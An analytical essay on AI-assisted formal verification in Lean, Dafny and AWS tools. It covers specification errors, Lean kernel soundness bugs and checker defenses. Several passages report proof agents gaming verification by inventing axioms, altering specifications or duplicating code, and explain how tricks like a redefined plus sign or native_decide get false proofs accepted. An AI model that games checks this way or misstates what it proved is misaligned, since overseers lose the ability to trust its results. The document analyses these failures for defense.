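Take a function that reports whether a number appears in a sorted list. The simple version compares the number with each entry in turn. The fast version, binary search, looks at the middle entry, discards the half of the list that can't contain the number, and repeats. On a list of a million entries, the simple version may need a million comparisons and binary search about 20. The theorem to prove is:

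for every sorted list l and number x, fast(l, x) = slow(l, x)

Any programmer can read the slow version and see that it is right. Binary search is easy to get wrong at the edges of the list, and the theorem rules out every such mistake.

This works less well when more than one answer is acceptable. Suppose the function returns the position of the number, and the number appears twice. The slow version returns the first position, while binary search may return either. Both answers are fine, but the theorem is false, and the AI would have to complicate the fast program just to return the first position too. Equivalence also doesn't help with a browser, because writing a slow browser requires the same decisions about badly written pages as writing a fast one.

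The method works best when the reference program already exists. *lf-lean* describes translating 1,276 statements and programs from Rocq into Lean. The tool generated a correctness specification for each translation automatically, because "correct" meant equivalent to the original. According to VentureBeat, the proofs of equivalence were automatic too. Theorem, the company behind *lf-lean*, sells verification, and it estimates that people would have needed three months for the translation and two and a half years for the proofs. Translation between two proof assistants is a favorable case, since both languages already have a precise mathematical meaning.

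Old business software would be a much larger market. De Moura mentions that AWS used AI to modernize 40 million lines of COBOL for Toyota. There, the old program can serve as the specification of the new one, so nobody needs to reconstruct what the original authors wanted. The new program would inherit the old one's bugs, and the proof would first need a formal account of how COBOL behaves.

### Translating rules into logic

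Cook's hopes for non-specialists rest on autoformalization, in which a person states a rule in ordinary language, a model translates it into a formula, and a solver works out what follows.

Suppose a company's rule is that employees get 20 days of leave after a year of service. A model might translate it as:

if months since start date ≥ 12, then leave = 20

The formula counts months of unpaid absence as service, although the sentence doesn't specify whether they count. It also sets no limit on leave for someone in their eleventh month. A good tool would show the user both cases and ask what the company wants.

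The company may not know what the specification should say. In his interview on All Things Distributed, Cook says that complex rules often contain contradictions that nobody notices until people try to agree on what the rules mean. Copyright is one of his examples. Some laws define a protected work as its author's own intellectual creation, yet also protect works that need no creative human input. Amazon had similar trouble settling the details of its virtual networks. Logic can expose such contradictions, but people have to resolve them. Galois had a similar problem with PDF, although a single company has the advantage that a manager can settle the disagreement.

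There is also no machine check that the formula means the same thing as the English sentence. De Moura suggests that AI can explain specifications in plain language to people who can't read them. This would help, but a model that misread the rule when translating it may well repeat the mistake in its explanation. Concrete cases, such as an employee who spent three months on unpaid leave, are a safer check because the user can judge them without relying on the model's explanation.

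### How a specification goes wrong

Consider a function that takes an account balance and an amount to withdraw, and returns the new balance.

A specification can be too weak, like a sorting specification that doesn't require the output to be a permutation of the input. If a specification for updating an account balance requires only that the new balance is never negative, a function that always returns zero meets it and empties every account.

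A specification can also be vacuous, meaning it holds whatever the program does. Suppose it describes what should happen when a withdrawal amount is positive and no larger than the balance. Another line, left over from a version that recorded withdrawals as negative numbers, assumes that the amount is below zero. No input meets both conditions, so the specification doesn't constrain the program, and a checker will accept a proof for any code.

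Finally, a specification can faithfully express the wrong intention. Suppose it requires the function to refuse any withdrawal above the balance and otherwise to subtract the amount exactly. The specification is precise and the proof is meaningful, but the bank has promised its customers a $500 overdraft, so the function will refuse withdrawals it should allow.

Tools can catch many errors of the first two kinds. A solver can look for an input that satisfies all the assumptions, and if there is none, the specification is vacuous. A programmer can check whether a specification is too weak by deliberately adding a bug to the code and seeing whether the proof still succeeds. Google DeepMind did a version of this when it put two old bugs back into Signal's code. The missing overdraft is harder to catch, because only someone who knows about the promise can notice it.

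*Testing Specifications In Dafny* (2024) observes that specification bugs occur in practice and can invalidate the assurance a proof provides. Since nobody can prove a specification correct, the paper proposes testing it.

De Moura argues that proving is itself a test, because a wrong assumption shows up as something the AI can't prove. This is true when a specification requires something false, as Spiwack's faulty invariant did. But weakening a specification makes it easier to prove, and a vacuous one is the easiest of all, so a successful proof doesn't alert the user that the specification is too weak.

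One of de Moura's examples depends on what the specification covers. An AI rewrites a library that encrypts web traffic, and the new code passes every test but takes slightly longer for some secret keys than for others, so an attacker who times it could learn about the key. He writes that a formal proof of constant-time behavior would catch this instantly. It would, but only if someone had included timing in the specification. The leaky version would satisfy a specification that covered only the encrypted output.

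### How well models write specifications

Models now do well on short, self-contained problems. Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026), in *Agentic Proving for Program Verification*, ran Claude Code on CLEVER, a Lean benchmark that tests writing specifications as well as programs and proofs. The agent produced what they call arguably valid specifications for 98.8% of the problems. The benchmark's stricter test requires a proof that the model's specification is equivalent to a reference one, and 81.3% passed. A specification can fail this test without being wrong, because the agent may not have found the proof or may have read an ambiguous problem differently. The true rate of valid specifications is probably between the two figures.

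Results are worse when models get no feedback. In *Evaluating LLM-Generated ACSL Annotations for Formal Verification*, Beg, O'Donoghue and Monahan (2026) gave three models one attempt at annotating each of 355 C programs. They compared the results with those of a simple script and a standard plugin, which both insert routine safety checks, such as checking that an array index is within bounds. The script and the plugin had the highest average proof success. DeepSeek-V3.2 came close to the plugin, while GPT-5.2 and OLMo 3.1 did worse and led to more frequent solver timeouts.

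This comparison puts the models at a disadvantage, because they also tried to specify what the programs were for, which the rule-based tools don't attempt. It is more worrying that some of the models' annotations were trivially true. Median proof success was 100% for all five methods, and the proof results alone would not have distinguished the trivial annotations from useful ones.

Models do even worse on programs with several functions. *Natural Language based Specification and Verification* (Li and Song, 2026) cites a benchmark on which models that had verified over 58% of single-function tasks verified only 3.69% of tasks with several interacting functions. The strongest model reached about 7% with eight attempts.

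Sun's agent nevertheless wrote the intermediate specifications for all of curve25519-dalek a few months later. It could run the checker after each attempt. If an inner function's specification is too weak, the proof of the function that calls it will fail, which tells the agent that something is missing. People wrote the top-level specifications, which have no caller whose proof would expose a weakness.

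Li and Song try to avoid formal languages altogether. Their system has a model summarize each C function in structured English, with entries such as "p must not have been previously freed". It starts with the functions that call no others and uses their summaries to check the functions that call them. This improved results on several groups of test programs, mostly for smaller models, but made them worse in some cases. The system covers only memory safety, where people already agree on what counts as an error, so the model has to work out how the functions depend on one another but not what the program is for.

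*Formal Modeling in Software Engineering with LLMs* (Newcomb and Ochoa, 2026) reviewed 34 peer-reviewed papers that appeared up to April 2026 and found that language models are generally good at producing and repairing syntax but struggle to make a formal model mean the right thing. Most of the papers date from 2025 or earlier, and peer review adds delay, so the review describes language models that are now a generation or more old.

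In *LLMs are bad at vibing specifications*, Wayne (2026) looked at what happens when beginners use these tools. He reports that 4% of the TLA+ specifications on GitHub now contain the word "Claude". He examined a project that had AI-written specifications in both TLA+ and Alloy. The Alloy specification, for a program that imports snapshots of data, defined an import as allowed if the policy accepts unsigned data or the snapshot is signed. It then checked that an import is not allowed if the policy rejects unsigned data and the snapshot is unsigned. The check merely restates the definition, so it could never fail for any interesting reason. The file also didn't compile, so nobody had run it.

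Wayne sees almost every AI-written specification state obvious properties and leave out subtle ones, which fail because of concurrency or because one bad step causes trouble several steps later. He thinks the subtle properties are the reason to use formal methods. He also thinks Kleppmann and de Moura overlook this problem, since specifications that are easy to write don't make software more correct if they verify nothing.

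Wayne also gives a counterexample. Cheng Huang, who had predicted an AI revolution in distributed systems, used a model to write a much better property, that a read never returns older data than a write committed before it. But Huang is an expert, and his system already had a complete specification in another language. Wayne usually gets more out of the models than his clients do, which he admits is good for his business. Even so, he and a client had just failed to get Claude to write a good liveness property, which states that something must eventually happen.

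Wayne asks how much language models lower the skill that formal methods require. If a programmer needs 20 hours of practice instead of 80, many more people will use formal methods, but if they need 75, hardly anything will change. He wrote this in March 2026 and warned that it might be obsolete by June. Some of it may be obsolete, since Specula's agents found bugs with their TLA+ models. But those agents had real code to test their TLA+ models against, which a beginner specifying something new does not have.

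### A programmer who writes only specifications

Unlike Wayne's beginners, Spiwack knew formal methods, and his SAT solver experiment at Tweag shows what the work is like for an expert. He chose a SAT solver because it was small but not trivial and had a clear specification, which gave the project a good chance of success. He wrote everything in Rocq but kept the specifications and the code in separate files as far as he could, to imitate a realistic project, where they would be in different languages.

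Even in this program, some parts were much harder to specify than others. The solver was simple, but its main invariant was hard. He found that the parser and the command-line interface can't really be specified, so he wrote the unspecified parts in OCaml, an ordinary programming language, after Rocq had exported the verified code to it. In most business software, the parts like the parser and the interface would be much larger than the part like the solver.

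The agent was useful when a specification was wrong. If it concluded that something couldn't be proved, it produced counterexamples, and Spiwack could question it further until he understood his mistake. He found its explanations quite good. De Moura describes this case, in which a failed proof improves the specification.

The agent was much less helpful when it could succeed by changing what had to be proved. Besides altering specifications and assuming lemmas, it once duplicated the whole program to avoid proving that a reorganized version was equivalent to the old one. Spiwack found these changes hard to spot, because a changed theorem statement is a line or two in a long list of updated proofs. He recommends keeping the statements that matter in a separate place, with trivial proofs attached, so that any edit to them stands out, though he hadn't done this himself.

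He also lost his understanding of the program. One proof file grew past 7,000 lines, and he doesn't know what is in it. When a proof took a long time, he couldn't tell whether the agent was on the wrong track or the proof was badly organized, so he couldn't step in. Still, writing the specification taught him a good deal about most of the code.

He estimated that programming by hand would have been faster, but he didn't time a hand-written version, and another programmer might have had a different experience. Still, he was an expert working on a program that suited the method, so an ordinary team with an ordinary application would probably find the method harder to use.

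### Who reviews an AI-written specification

Proofcraft's founders warned that AI-written specifications can give a false sense of security, Inc. Russia reported. The warning matters more once there is a proof, because a program proved to meet a trivial specification appears to have passed the strictest check available. The trivially true, fully proved annotations that Beg and colleagues collected are a small example.

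Their warning doesn't rule out AI-written drafts if experts review them, as they did for Signal. ETV Bharat reports that agents also audited the finished Signal proof and marked about 1% of the codebase for people to examine. If that refers to the 6.5 million lines of Lean, it is about 65,000 lines, several times the length of the seL4 kernel. DeepMind could call on specialists to read them, but most software teams can't.

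Putting the specification where developers already look might help. In a June 2026 talk published by Lean (2026), the speakers describe Anneal, a tool from a Google team that works on unsafe Rust, the part of the language in which the compiler's memory checks don't fully apply. Unsafe code accounts for about two thirds of vulnerabilities in Rust software, and developers have usually recorded the conditions that make it safe only in prose comments. With Anneal, they write the conditions in Lean inside those comments, and a coding agent has written some unsafe code and proved it sound against them. People who know what the code is for then review the specification, although they have to learn to read some Lean.

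Some specifications also need review by people who aren't engineers. De Moura points out that a specification for a medical device or a voting system encodes values, and asks who decides what "correct" means. He thinks a formal, public specification at least makes those choices open to audit. That helps only if people outside the field can follow it, and specifying what counts as harm to people is harder still. Metz notes in *Cyber Defence* that even with ordinary software, designers can't anticipate everything that will go wrong once people start using it.

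## What a machine-checked proof does not guarantee

Donaldson and de Moura both argue that a language model's mistakes do little harm, because the checker rejects a bad proof whoever wrote it. De Moura goes further and writes that a proof "cannot be gamed", which holds when the checker is correct and the statement it checks is the one the user has in mind. But in the summer of 2026, people working with language models found several ways to make Lean accept false statements. Even with a correct specification, the user has to trust the kernel, the axioms, the definitions, the model of the programming language, the compiler and the hardware.

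### Bugs in the kernel

On 25 July 2026 Ramana Kumar published a Lean "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, made with AI assistance. The conjecture is that if you start with any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add one when it is odd, you always reach 1. Kumar's proof was wrong, but it had no placeholders, and both Lean's kernel and nanoda, a separate kernel that Chris Bailey wrote in Rust, accepted it.

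skybrian, in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, quotes de Moura's explanation. A Lean data type can have a phantom parameter, meaning one that none of its fields mention. When the kernel processed certain nested definitions, it generated a helper type, and the phantom parameters dropped out. The kernel therefore never checked what the author had put there. An author who put a malformed expression in that position could derive `False`, a statement that should have no proof. Everything follows from `False`, including the negation of the Collatz conjecture.

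The part of Lean that reads ordinary source code does check that position. To get around this check, an author needs a metaprogram, code that runs while Lean processes a file and can pass definitions straight to the kernel. Kiran Gopinathan reduced Kumar's proof to a short proof of `False` and reported it on 28 July. The developers had a fix within an hour.

Nanoda checked that position but had an unrelated bug, which was fixed a week before Gopinathan's report. In the position Lean's kernel didn't check, Kumar's proof had an expression that the old version of nanoda wrongly accepted. Kumar believes the timing was a coincidence but can't rule out that the model had seen the nanoda bug report.

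Lean's developers fixed at least eight soundness bugs, including this one, between 22 July and 14 September. A soundness bug can make Lean accept a false statement as proved. The table shows the five bugs whose finders the developers named. Comparator, in the last column, is the tool they recommend for checking proofs from untrusted sources.

| What went wrong | Fixed | Found by | What other checks did |
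|---|---|---|---|
| The kernel allowed stray variables in one kind of definition | 22 July | Patrick Hulin, with GPT-5.6 Sol | The bug did not affect comparator |
| The kernel skipped phantom parameters | 28 July | Ramana Kumar, with AI assistance | Comparator alone accepted false proofs, but an up-to-date nanoda rejects them |
| The answer to a comparison depended on earlier comparisons | 14 September | Daniel Selsam, with OpenAI's internal models | Nanoda catches both known exploits |
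| The kernel treated an unclear case as "not a proposition" instead of rejecting it | 14 September | Selsam, with the same models | Nanoda accepted the false proof too |
| A 32-bit counter in Lean's runtime overflowed | 14 September | Selsam, with the same models | Kernels that don't use Lean's runtime were safe |

Lean (2026) stresses in the notes to version 4.34.0 that the three September bugs need a deliberately constructed input, so they pose little risk to people who check only their own proofs. But a proof agent is more like an untrusted source, especially if its training rewarded it for getting proofs past the checker.

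People were searching Lean unusually hard with new models, so the cluster of bugs doesn't show that Lean is worse than its rivals. Lawrence Paulson, who created Isabelle, notes in Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?* that Isabelle and many other proof assistants have had soundness bugs, and says that a "monstrous" new one could turn up tomorrow. The public issue tracker for the proof assistant Agda has a label for proofs of `False`, which at one count covered 74 closed issues and nine open ones.

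### Extra axioms

A correct kernel can also accept a proof that assumes something false. An axiom is a statement that the kernel accepts without proof. Lean proofs typically use at most three standard axioms, but an author can add others, and the kernel will accept whatever follows from them. Sun's agent invented axioms for 11 proofs about curve25519-dalek.

Lean's `native_decide` command adds an axiom less visibly. It compiles a program that decides whether a statement is true, runs it, and records the answer as an axiom. This is useful for large calculations, but the user has to trust Lean's compiler and runtime as well as its kernel.

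Trail of Bits' *A "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) shows that Lean could accept a proof of a contradiction when a function's compiled code didn't match its logical definition. The security firm found such a mismatch while testing GPT-5.6 on code review, in a function that extracts part of a string. When asked for one byte at an extremely large position, the function's logical definition returns the empty string, but the compiled version returned the whole original string. The firm proved the first result by ordinary evaluation and the second with `native_decide`. Together, the results imply that an empty string equals a non-empty one, and the firm used that contradiction to "prove" Fermat's Last Theorem in a few lines. Lean's developers fixed a related memory error within about three hours and the mismatch five days later.

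An agent may use `native_decide` without trying to deceive. Dan Piponi, replying to a post by regehr (2026), described asking Codex for a proof of a standard theorem that involves checking many cases. Codex used `native_decide`, so accepting the proof meant trusting Lean's runtime as well, which Piponi said he wasn't ready to do.

### Definitions that mislead

Even with a sound kernel and no extra axioms, a theorem may not mean what it appears to mean. Jason Rute (2025), who works on machine learning for theorem proving, gives a two-line example in Lean. The first line makes the plus sign on whole numbers mean multiplication within the file. The second states that 1 + 0 = 0, which is now true because 1 × 0 = 0. The file passes the build, the standard re-checking tool and the axiom audit, and Lean still displays 1 + 0 = 0 when a user prints the theorem.

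In an earlier case, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek seems to have found a bug that suppressed Lean's usual warning about unfinished proofs. The theorem never entered the list of proved results, so the re-checking tool reported no error.

People also make mistakes of this kind, and the mistakes can go unnoticed for a long time. De Moura reports that Ilya Sergey's group, while verifying the Rabia consensus protocol, found an inconsistency in an earlier formal verification that two separate tools had missed.

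### From the program to the chip

A proof about a program applies to a mathematical model of the program, and the two may differ. An agent that rewrites code in Lean before verifying it may simplify away the bug the user wanted to find. Even a faithful translation can idealize the computer's arithmetic. For example, differential privacy adds random noise to published statistics so that they reveal little about any one person. The usual proofs assume real numbers, but computers use floating-point numbers with limited precision, and the computer scientist Ilya Mironov exploited the difference to break the privacy guarantee. Those proofs were done on paper, but a machine-checked proof about real numbers would have had the same gap.

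A proof about source code covers the running program only if the compiler preserves the code's meaning. Such a proof would not have revealed the compiler bug that Lazaropoulos and Paraskevopoulou's agent found in the smart-contract project. SampCert, a verified library for differential privacy, avoids Lean's compiler by exporting its code with a custom program, but according to Lean, its users must then trust that program instead.

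Bugs in a proof checker or the software it depends on can make it accept a false proof. Lean's runtime counts the references to each object in memory to determine when to free the object. On a machine with at least 18 GB of free memory, an attacker could make the 32-bit counter wrap around. Lean's kernel would then use memory that the runtime had already freed, which the attacker could exploit to prove `False`. Lean also now requires a recent version of GMP, a widely used arithmetic library, because bugs in older versions could make Lean produce unsound results in rare cases.

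Nearly every software proof assumes that the hardware works as described. The Rowhammer attack violates that assumption by reading one row of memory so rapidly that bits flip in neighboring rows. A proof could allow for memory that changes at random, but few useful programs could then be proved correct.

### Why a model might exploit the checker

Reinforcement learning strengthens whatever behavior earns a reward. If a model is rewarded whenever Lean accepts its file, redefining the plus sign earns as much as proving the intended theorem and takes far less work. Rute warned in May 2025 that models trained this way could find such tricks and learn to use them repeatedly. Tan's models had learned to exploit loose specifications in much the same way.

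Proof tools give a model many ways to get a false proof accepted. Lean's tactics, the commands that build proofs, are programs that can do anything when they run. According to Lean's manual, building a malicious library can compromise the user's computer, after which no further check can be trusted. ACL2, another prover, accepts arbitrary Lisp code if the user marks it as trusted, and a file that does so can "prove" that 1 + 1 = 3. Developers can't just remove these features, because they have legitimate uses, such as connecting proofs to real programs.

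The 2026 bugs show that models are good at finding subtle holes. After Selsam's models found the comparison bug, an OpenAI agent built two exploits for it. But Hulin and Selsam were looking for flaws, so this is weaker evidence of what an agent does when asked for an ordinary proof. The things agents have done unprompted are cruder. Sun's agent invented axioms, and Spiwack's altered specifications. A careful user can catch both, so the more immediate danger is probably that a user will see that the proof passed and not run the other checks.

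### Defenses and what they miss

The simplest defense is an axiom audit. In Lean, a user types `#print axioms` and the name of a theorem to see every axiom the theorem depends on. For the false proof of Fermat's theorem, the list contained the three standard axioms and a fourth that `native_decide` had added. An audit also exposes invented axioms and leftover placeholders. It doesn't detect a redefined plus sign or a kernel bug like Kumar's, which can let a false proof through without an extra axiom.

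Comparator also checks that the agent has proved the theorem the user wrote. The user states the theorem in a challenge file, with a placeholder for the proof, and the agent supplies a solution file. According to Lean's description, the user also lists which theorems to compare and which axioms to permit. Rute's trick fails because the plus sign in the challenge file still means addition. The method depends on a person writing or reviewing the challenge file, including every definition it uses.

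Comparator doesn't help if the kernel it relies on is wrong. Lean (2026) warned in July that the phantom-parameter bug could be exploited even when comparator was used. The notes to version 4.33.0 (Lean, 2026) list another such bug that only a second kernel would catch. Comparator can run nanoda as that second kernel, but the example configuration leaves it off.

Checking a proof with several independent kernels helps because an attacker has to fool all of them. Lean stores each proof as data that other programs can read, and its developers run a public site, the Lean Kernel Arena, that tests competing kernels on hard cases. One of these cases, *Test "nat-rec-rules"*, contains a false proof that the kernel nanoda used to accept. A kernel has to derive the rules for computing with each new type itself and compare them with the rules in the file. The test catches kernels that compare the file's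 rules with themselves, which always succeeds.

However, these kernels are not fully independent. Nanoda shared one of the September bugs with Lean's own kernel. Lean4lean, a kernel written in Lean, also had the phantom-parameter bug, because that part of its code was ported from the original. *Lean4Lean* (2024) reports a proof that parts of this kernel are correct, and the work uncovered a soundness bug. Verifying a kernel is a stronger defense than adding another unverified one, but only for the parts that the proof covers.

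Paulson (2026), in *Why not just use Lean?*, argues that keeping complete proofs is unnecessary. In his preferred design, which Isabelle uses, theorems are a protected data type in the programming language, and only the rules of logic can create one. Any value of that type must therefore be a theorem, provided the rules and the language are sound, so the system can discard the proof. This saves a lot of memory, but a second kernel can't check the proof unless the user has Isabelle export it. That limitation matters more when the proof came from a model than when it came from a trusted colleague.

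Mathematicians now rely heavily on these defenses. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge of Anthropic announced a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, a famous open problem about prime numbers, that he had found with Claude. The proof is about 17 million lines of Lean, far too many for people to check. The Lean FRO ran it through Lean's checker and declared "full confidence" the next day, according to Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*. The article argues that a bug in one kernel is unlikely to be present in another. The summer's exceptions weaken that argument, but a false proof would still have to exploit flaws in every up-to-date kernel that people ran it through.

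### Proof assistants or solvers

De Moura thinks agents should write proofs in a proof assistant instead of handing the problem to an SMT solver. He objects to the poor feedback and unstable proofs described earlier. In its June slides, the Lean FRO says that his own solver, Z3, found thousands of defects at Microsoft but was too unstable for proofs about whole programs. The Lean FRO also criticizes Dafny's "vast" trusted base.

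The complaint about the trusted base is more serious than the one about broken proofs. A bug in the solver or the translation can let a wrong program through, whereas a solver that stops accepting a correct program only wastes the developer's time. Agents also make broken proofs easier to fix, as Ochem found with his old SPARK proofs.

Lean proofs can also break when Lean is updated. Version 4.33.0 changed a default setting so that some existing lemmas no longer apply, and its release notes explain how to repair affected proofs.

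The best argument for auto-active verifiers is that they get more done with less effort. Models did much better in Dafny than in Lean on the 2025 benchmark, though on different tasks. In an online discussion of de Moura's essay, one programmer who loves Lean finds Dafny, or a hybrid such as F\*, better suited to large developments because these languages separate the code from its contracts. Sun's agent verified a whole production library with Verus, so solver-based tools can support long proofs by agents.

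The Lean FRO acknowledges that proof assistants have not scaled well at turning a program and its specification into formulas to prove, and it cites Adam Chlipala's group for the same finding in Rocq. It is trying to close the gap with Velvet, a Dafny-style verifier that runs inside Lean. Velvet used to be about three times slower than Dafny. After its developers moved it to a new framework, it was faster than Dafny on 24 of 27 benchmarks and competitive on the other three. These are preliminary results from Lean's own developers. If they hold up on real programs, users could work as they do in Dafny and have Lean's kernel check the proofs, which would resolve much of the disagreement.

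### Whether verified parts make a verified whole

De Moura's plan to rebuild the software stack piece by piece depends on his claim that components proved correct against a shared specification are guaranteed to work together.

A commenter in the same discussion objects that components that each meet their own specification can still interact and violate a property of the whole system. The commenter calls this one of the most common ways that formally verified code fails in production, and points to examples that the computer scientist Pamela Zave collected.

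Two features can each be proved correct and still produce a result the user doesn't want when they are combined. Suppose Alice blocks calls from Carol, and the blocking feature provably rejects any call Carol makes to Alice. Bob forwards his calls to Alice, and the forwarding feature provably sends every incoming call to the number he chose. When Carol phones Bob, Alice's phone rings. Both features meet their specifications, but Alice wanted no calls from Carol at all, including forwarded ones.

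Another commenter suggests that by "shared specification" de Moura may mean a specification for the whole system. The claim holds on that reading, but somebody has to write that specification and prove that the components' guarantees imply it. If an engineer states that a blocked caller must never reach Alice by any route, the proof will fail and expose the conflict with forwarding, but if nobody thinks to state this requirement, every proof will pass.

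De Moura is right about mismatched assumptions at a common interface, but he overstates the case when he writes that you can verify each piece and "know the whole is sound". A system can have too many interfaces for this to be easy, and language models were much worse at verifying programs with several interacting functions than single functions. The components' proofs must also fit together, and the two proofs of Signal's cryptography currently don't.

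### Bugs that testing found in verified code

Wilson claims that Antithesis found more bugs by testing code it had paid to verify. Inc. Russia's account doesn't give the number of bugs, so we can't tell from it whether verification improved the code.

Tests could have found such bugs even if every proof was correct, because running the real program under injected faults tests the compiler, the unverified code next to the verified part, and assumptions such as a disk that never loses data. A proof about the source code assumes that all of these are correct. Tests can also reveal a gap in the specification, as when an agent's verified SPARK code failed on its first encrypted exchange with OpenSSH. De Moura considers testing and proof complementary.

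## Where AI-assisted verification is already in use

Several companies use formal verification in products that people depend on, but the role of language models in that work varies widely. The table lists the main cases.

| System | What the tool checks or proves | Tool | Language model's part | Who makes the claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AWS access and network queries | Whether a given kind of request or connection is possible | SAT and SMT solvers | None in the answer, though models can call the tools | AWS |
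| Amazon's data-flow analysis | Rules such as "credentials are never logged" | Static analysis of code and infrastructure | None reported | AWS |
| Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock | Whether a chatbot's answer agrees with a set of rules | SMT solver | Translates the rules and each answer into logic | AWS |
| SymCrypt, Microsoft's cryptographic library | Properties of its Rust code | Lean | Not stated | Its developers |
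| Monad, a blockchain | That accepted transactions can pay their fees, and parts of the C++ code | Rocq | None in mid-2025, much of the proof work since | Category Labs, which works on Monad |
| Aristotle, an AI system from Harmonic | C programs and chip designs | Lean, in its earlier work | Writes the proofs | Harmonic and a customer |

Every claim in the table comes from the people who built or use the system. An outsider can rerun a published proof, but otherwise has to rely on what the company says.

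### Access rules and data flows at AWS

Byron Cook told Software Engineering Daily that when he joined AWS, he listed its top 20 security concerns and chose the four or five that his methods could help with. Two of them were customers' access policies and virtual networks. Questions about policies and networks are decidable, unlike the general question of whether a program is correct, so a solver can always answer them given enough time.

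An access policy is a list of rules about who may do what with which resource. Suppose a company lets its employees read a folder of invoices, and also lets in anyone whose role is called "auditor". To check whether an outsider can read the invoices, the tool treats the requester, the action and the folder as variables, and uses the solver to search for an outside request that the policy allows. The solver finds an outsider who has created a role called "auditor" in their own account. If the company corrects the rule and the solver then shows that no such request exists, the result covers every possible request, which no list of test requests could do.

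Three AWS products, IAM Access Analyzer, VPC Reachability Analyzer and S3 Block Public Access, rely on solvers of this kind. In *Neurosymbolic Characterization for Reliable Access Control Policy Analysis*, Vatsa, Hall and Eiers (2025) found that language models explained policies fluently but could not reason reliably about their exact meaning, even when the model's own explanation was used as the specification. This is a reason not to replace the solver with a language model. Their tool computes the set of allowed requests exactly and uses a model only to help simplify the description. In a user study, the tool raised people's accuracy on the hardest part of reviewing a policy change from 39% to 93%. So a policy's owner may need help understanding it even when a solver can analyze it exactly.

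According to All Things Distributed, Cook's team has also proved the correctness of the engine that applies these policies, AWS's cryptographic code, and the virtualization layer that keeps customers on the same machine apart. This work took a decade, so much of it predates proof agents.

Cedar is an open-source policy language from AWS. Its developers model its authorization engine in Lean and prove properties of the model. The proofs don't cover the Rust code that customers run, so the developers also feed random inputs to both the model and that code and compare the results.

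AWS uses Cedar in Bedrock AgentCore, a service for running AI agents, to limit what an agent may do. *AutoCedar* (2026) cites a May 2026 AWS security post on why the company chose Cedar. The limits are enforced outside the model, so an agent can't get past them by misunderstanding its instructions, but someone still has to write the limits.

*Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* (2026) describes a research system for that step. A language model reads the agent's instructions and the list of tools it can use, and writes Cedar policies. A conventional program rejects policies with syntax errors, contradictions or rules that can never apply. The system also uses a language model to judge whether the policy matches the original English. Only the conventional program's checks are deterministic, so a valid policy with the wrong meaning gets through if the judging model misses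 the error.

The AWS security team uses data-flow analysis across all of Amazon to enforce invariants such as "all data at rest is encrypted" and "credentials are never logged". The tools analyze the code and infrastructure of an entire service to work out where data could flow. To establish that a service never logs credentials, they must rule out every path from a point where credentials enter to a point that writes logs.

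This avoids most of the specification work, because one rule applies to thousands of programs and nobody has to specify what each program is for. The rule also applies to code that agents write. But "credentials are never logged" is a much weaker guarantee than "this service is correct", and Cook gave no figures for violations found or false alarms.

Kiro, AWS's agent-based programming environment, reaches ordinary developers more directly, but it generates tests rather than proofs. Cook hopes to go further with Strata, which AWS has open-sourced. It translates programs in languages such as Python, Java and Rust into a common form whose meaning is defined in Lean, so that a model can write Lean proofs about the original program. Cook says products built on Strata are still to come.

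### How Bedrock turns a policy document into logic

Bedrock is AWS's service for building applications on language models, and automated reasoning checks are one of its safeguards. AWS made them generally available in August 2025. AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks concepts* explains the process with the example of parental leave:

1. The customer uploads a document such as an HR handbook.
2. The system splits the document into single statements and extracts variables and rules. One variable records whether the employee works full-time, another the number of months they have worked, and a third whether they are eligible for parental leave. The rule is: if full-time and months > 12, then eligible.
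3. The system produces a report that links each rule to the sentences supporting it, with scores for how much of the document the rules cover and how accurately. The customer corrects the rules and tests them on sample questions.
4. Once the chatbot is running, an employee writes that they work full-time, have been there for 18 months, and want to know whether they can take parental leave. The chatbot says yes.
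5. Several language models separately translate this exchange into the policy's variables: full-time = true, months = 18, and the claim eligible = true.
6. The system compares the translations. If two out of three models agreed, the confidence score would be 0.67. If the score is below a threshold that the customer sets, the system reports the exchange as ambiguous.
7. An SMT solver checks the claim against the rules.

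The solver checks whether the claim could be true and whether it could be false, given the rules and the facts about the employee. Here it can't be false, so the result is "valid". If the chatbot had said no, the claim couldn't be true and the result would be "invalid". If the claim could be true or false, the result is "satisfiable", meaning the rules don't settle the question.

The example also shows how a policy can be too weak. Suppose a full-time employee with six months of service asks the same question, and the chatbot wrongly says yes. The rule lists who is eligible without excluding anyone else, so the answer doesn't contradict it. The result is "satisfiable", and one option AWS suggests for that result is to show the user the answer with a caveat. To catch the mistake, the company has to add a rule that nobody else is eligible.

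Translation also depends on the variable descriptions, which no solver checks. If the description of the months variable is just "How long the employee has worked", the models may not convert "2 years" into 24. AWS calls these descriptions the most important factor in translation accuracy.

AWS's *What are Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?* lists further limits. The checks work only in US English. They return findings but don't block answers, so the application has to decide how to respond. A "valid" result covers only what the policy's variables capture. In AWS's example, someone claims they can submit homework late because they have a fake doctor's note. If no variable records whether the note is genuine, the claim may pass.

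### What "up to 99%" measures

In *Automated Reasoning checks is now available in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* (2025), AWS claims up to 99% accuracy "at detecting correct responses from LLMs". The errors come mainly from the language models that translate text into logic, since the solver's answers are sound if the translation is right.

The claim probably rests on tests like those Bayless, Buliani and colleagues (2025) describe in *A neurosymbolic approach to natural language formalization and verification*. They report over 99% soundness and a near-zero rate of false positives, meaning answers that the system declares valid although the rules don't support them.

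A system can do very well on that measure and still be of limited use. Suppose a chatbot gives 1,000 answers, 800 of them right, and the system declares 300 valid but is wrong about one. It has certified only 0.5% of the wrong answers, and 99.7% of its certificates are correct, but it has left 501 right answers unconfirmed. That might be acceptable to a bank but not to a company that wants its chatbot to answer most questions by itself.

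Bayless and colleagues, who include Cook, mostly work at AWS and tested their own product on their own benchmarks. A high score also doesn't help a customer whose rules are wrong, and Cook says customers' rules often turn out to contain errors once a chatbot starts using them. In June 2026, AWS announced tools for improving policies with less manual effort and acknowledged that the results depend on how well the customer has defined the policy (*Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails add new policy refinement workflows*, 2026).

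These checks let people who have never written a proof use formal logic, so they are the best evidence so far for Cook's prediction about specification. However, they verify a chatbot's answers rather than software.

### Cryptography and privacy code

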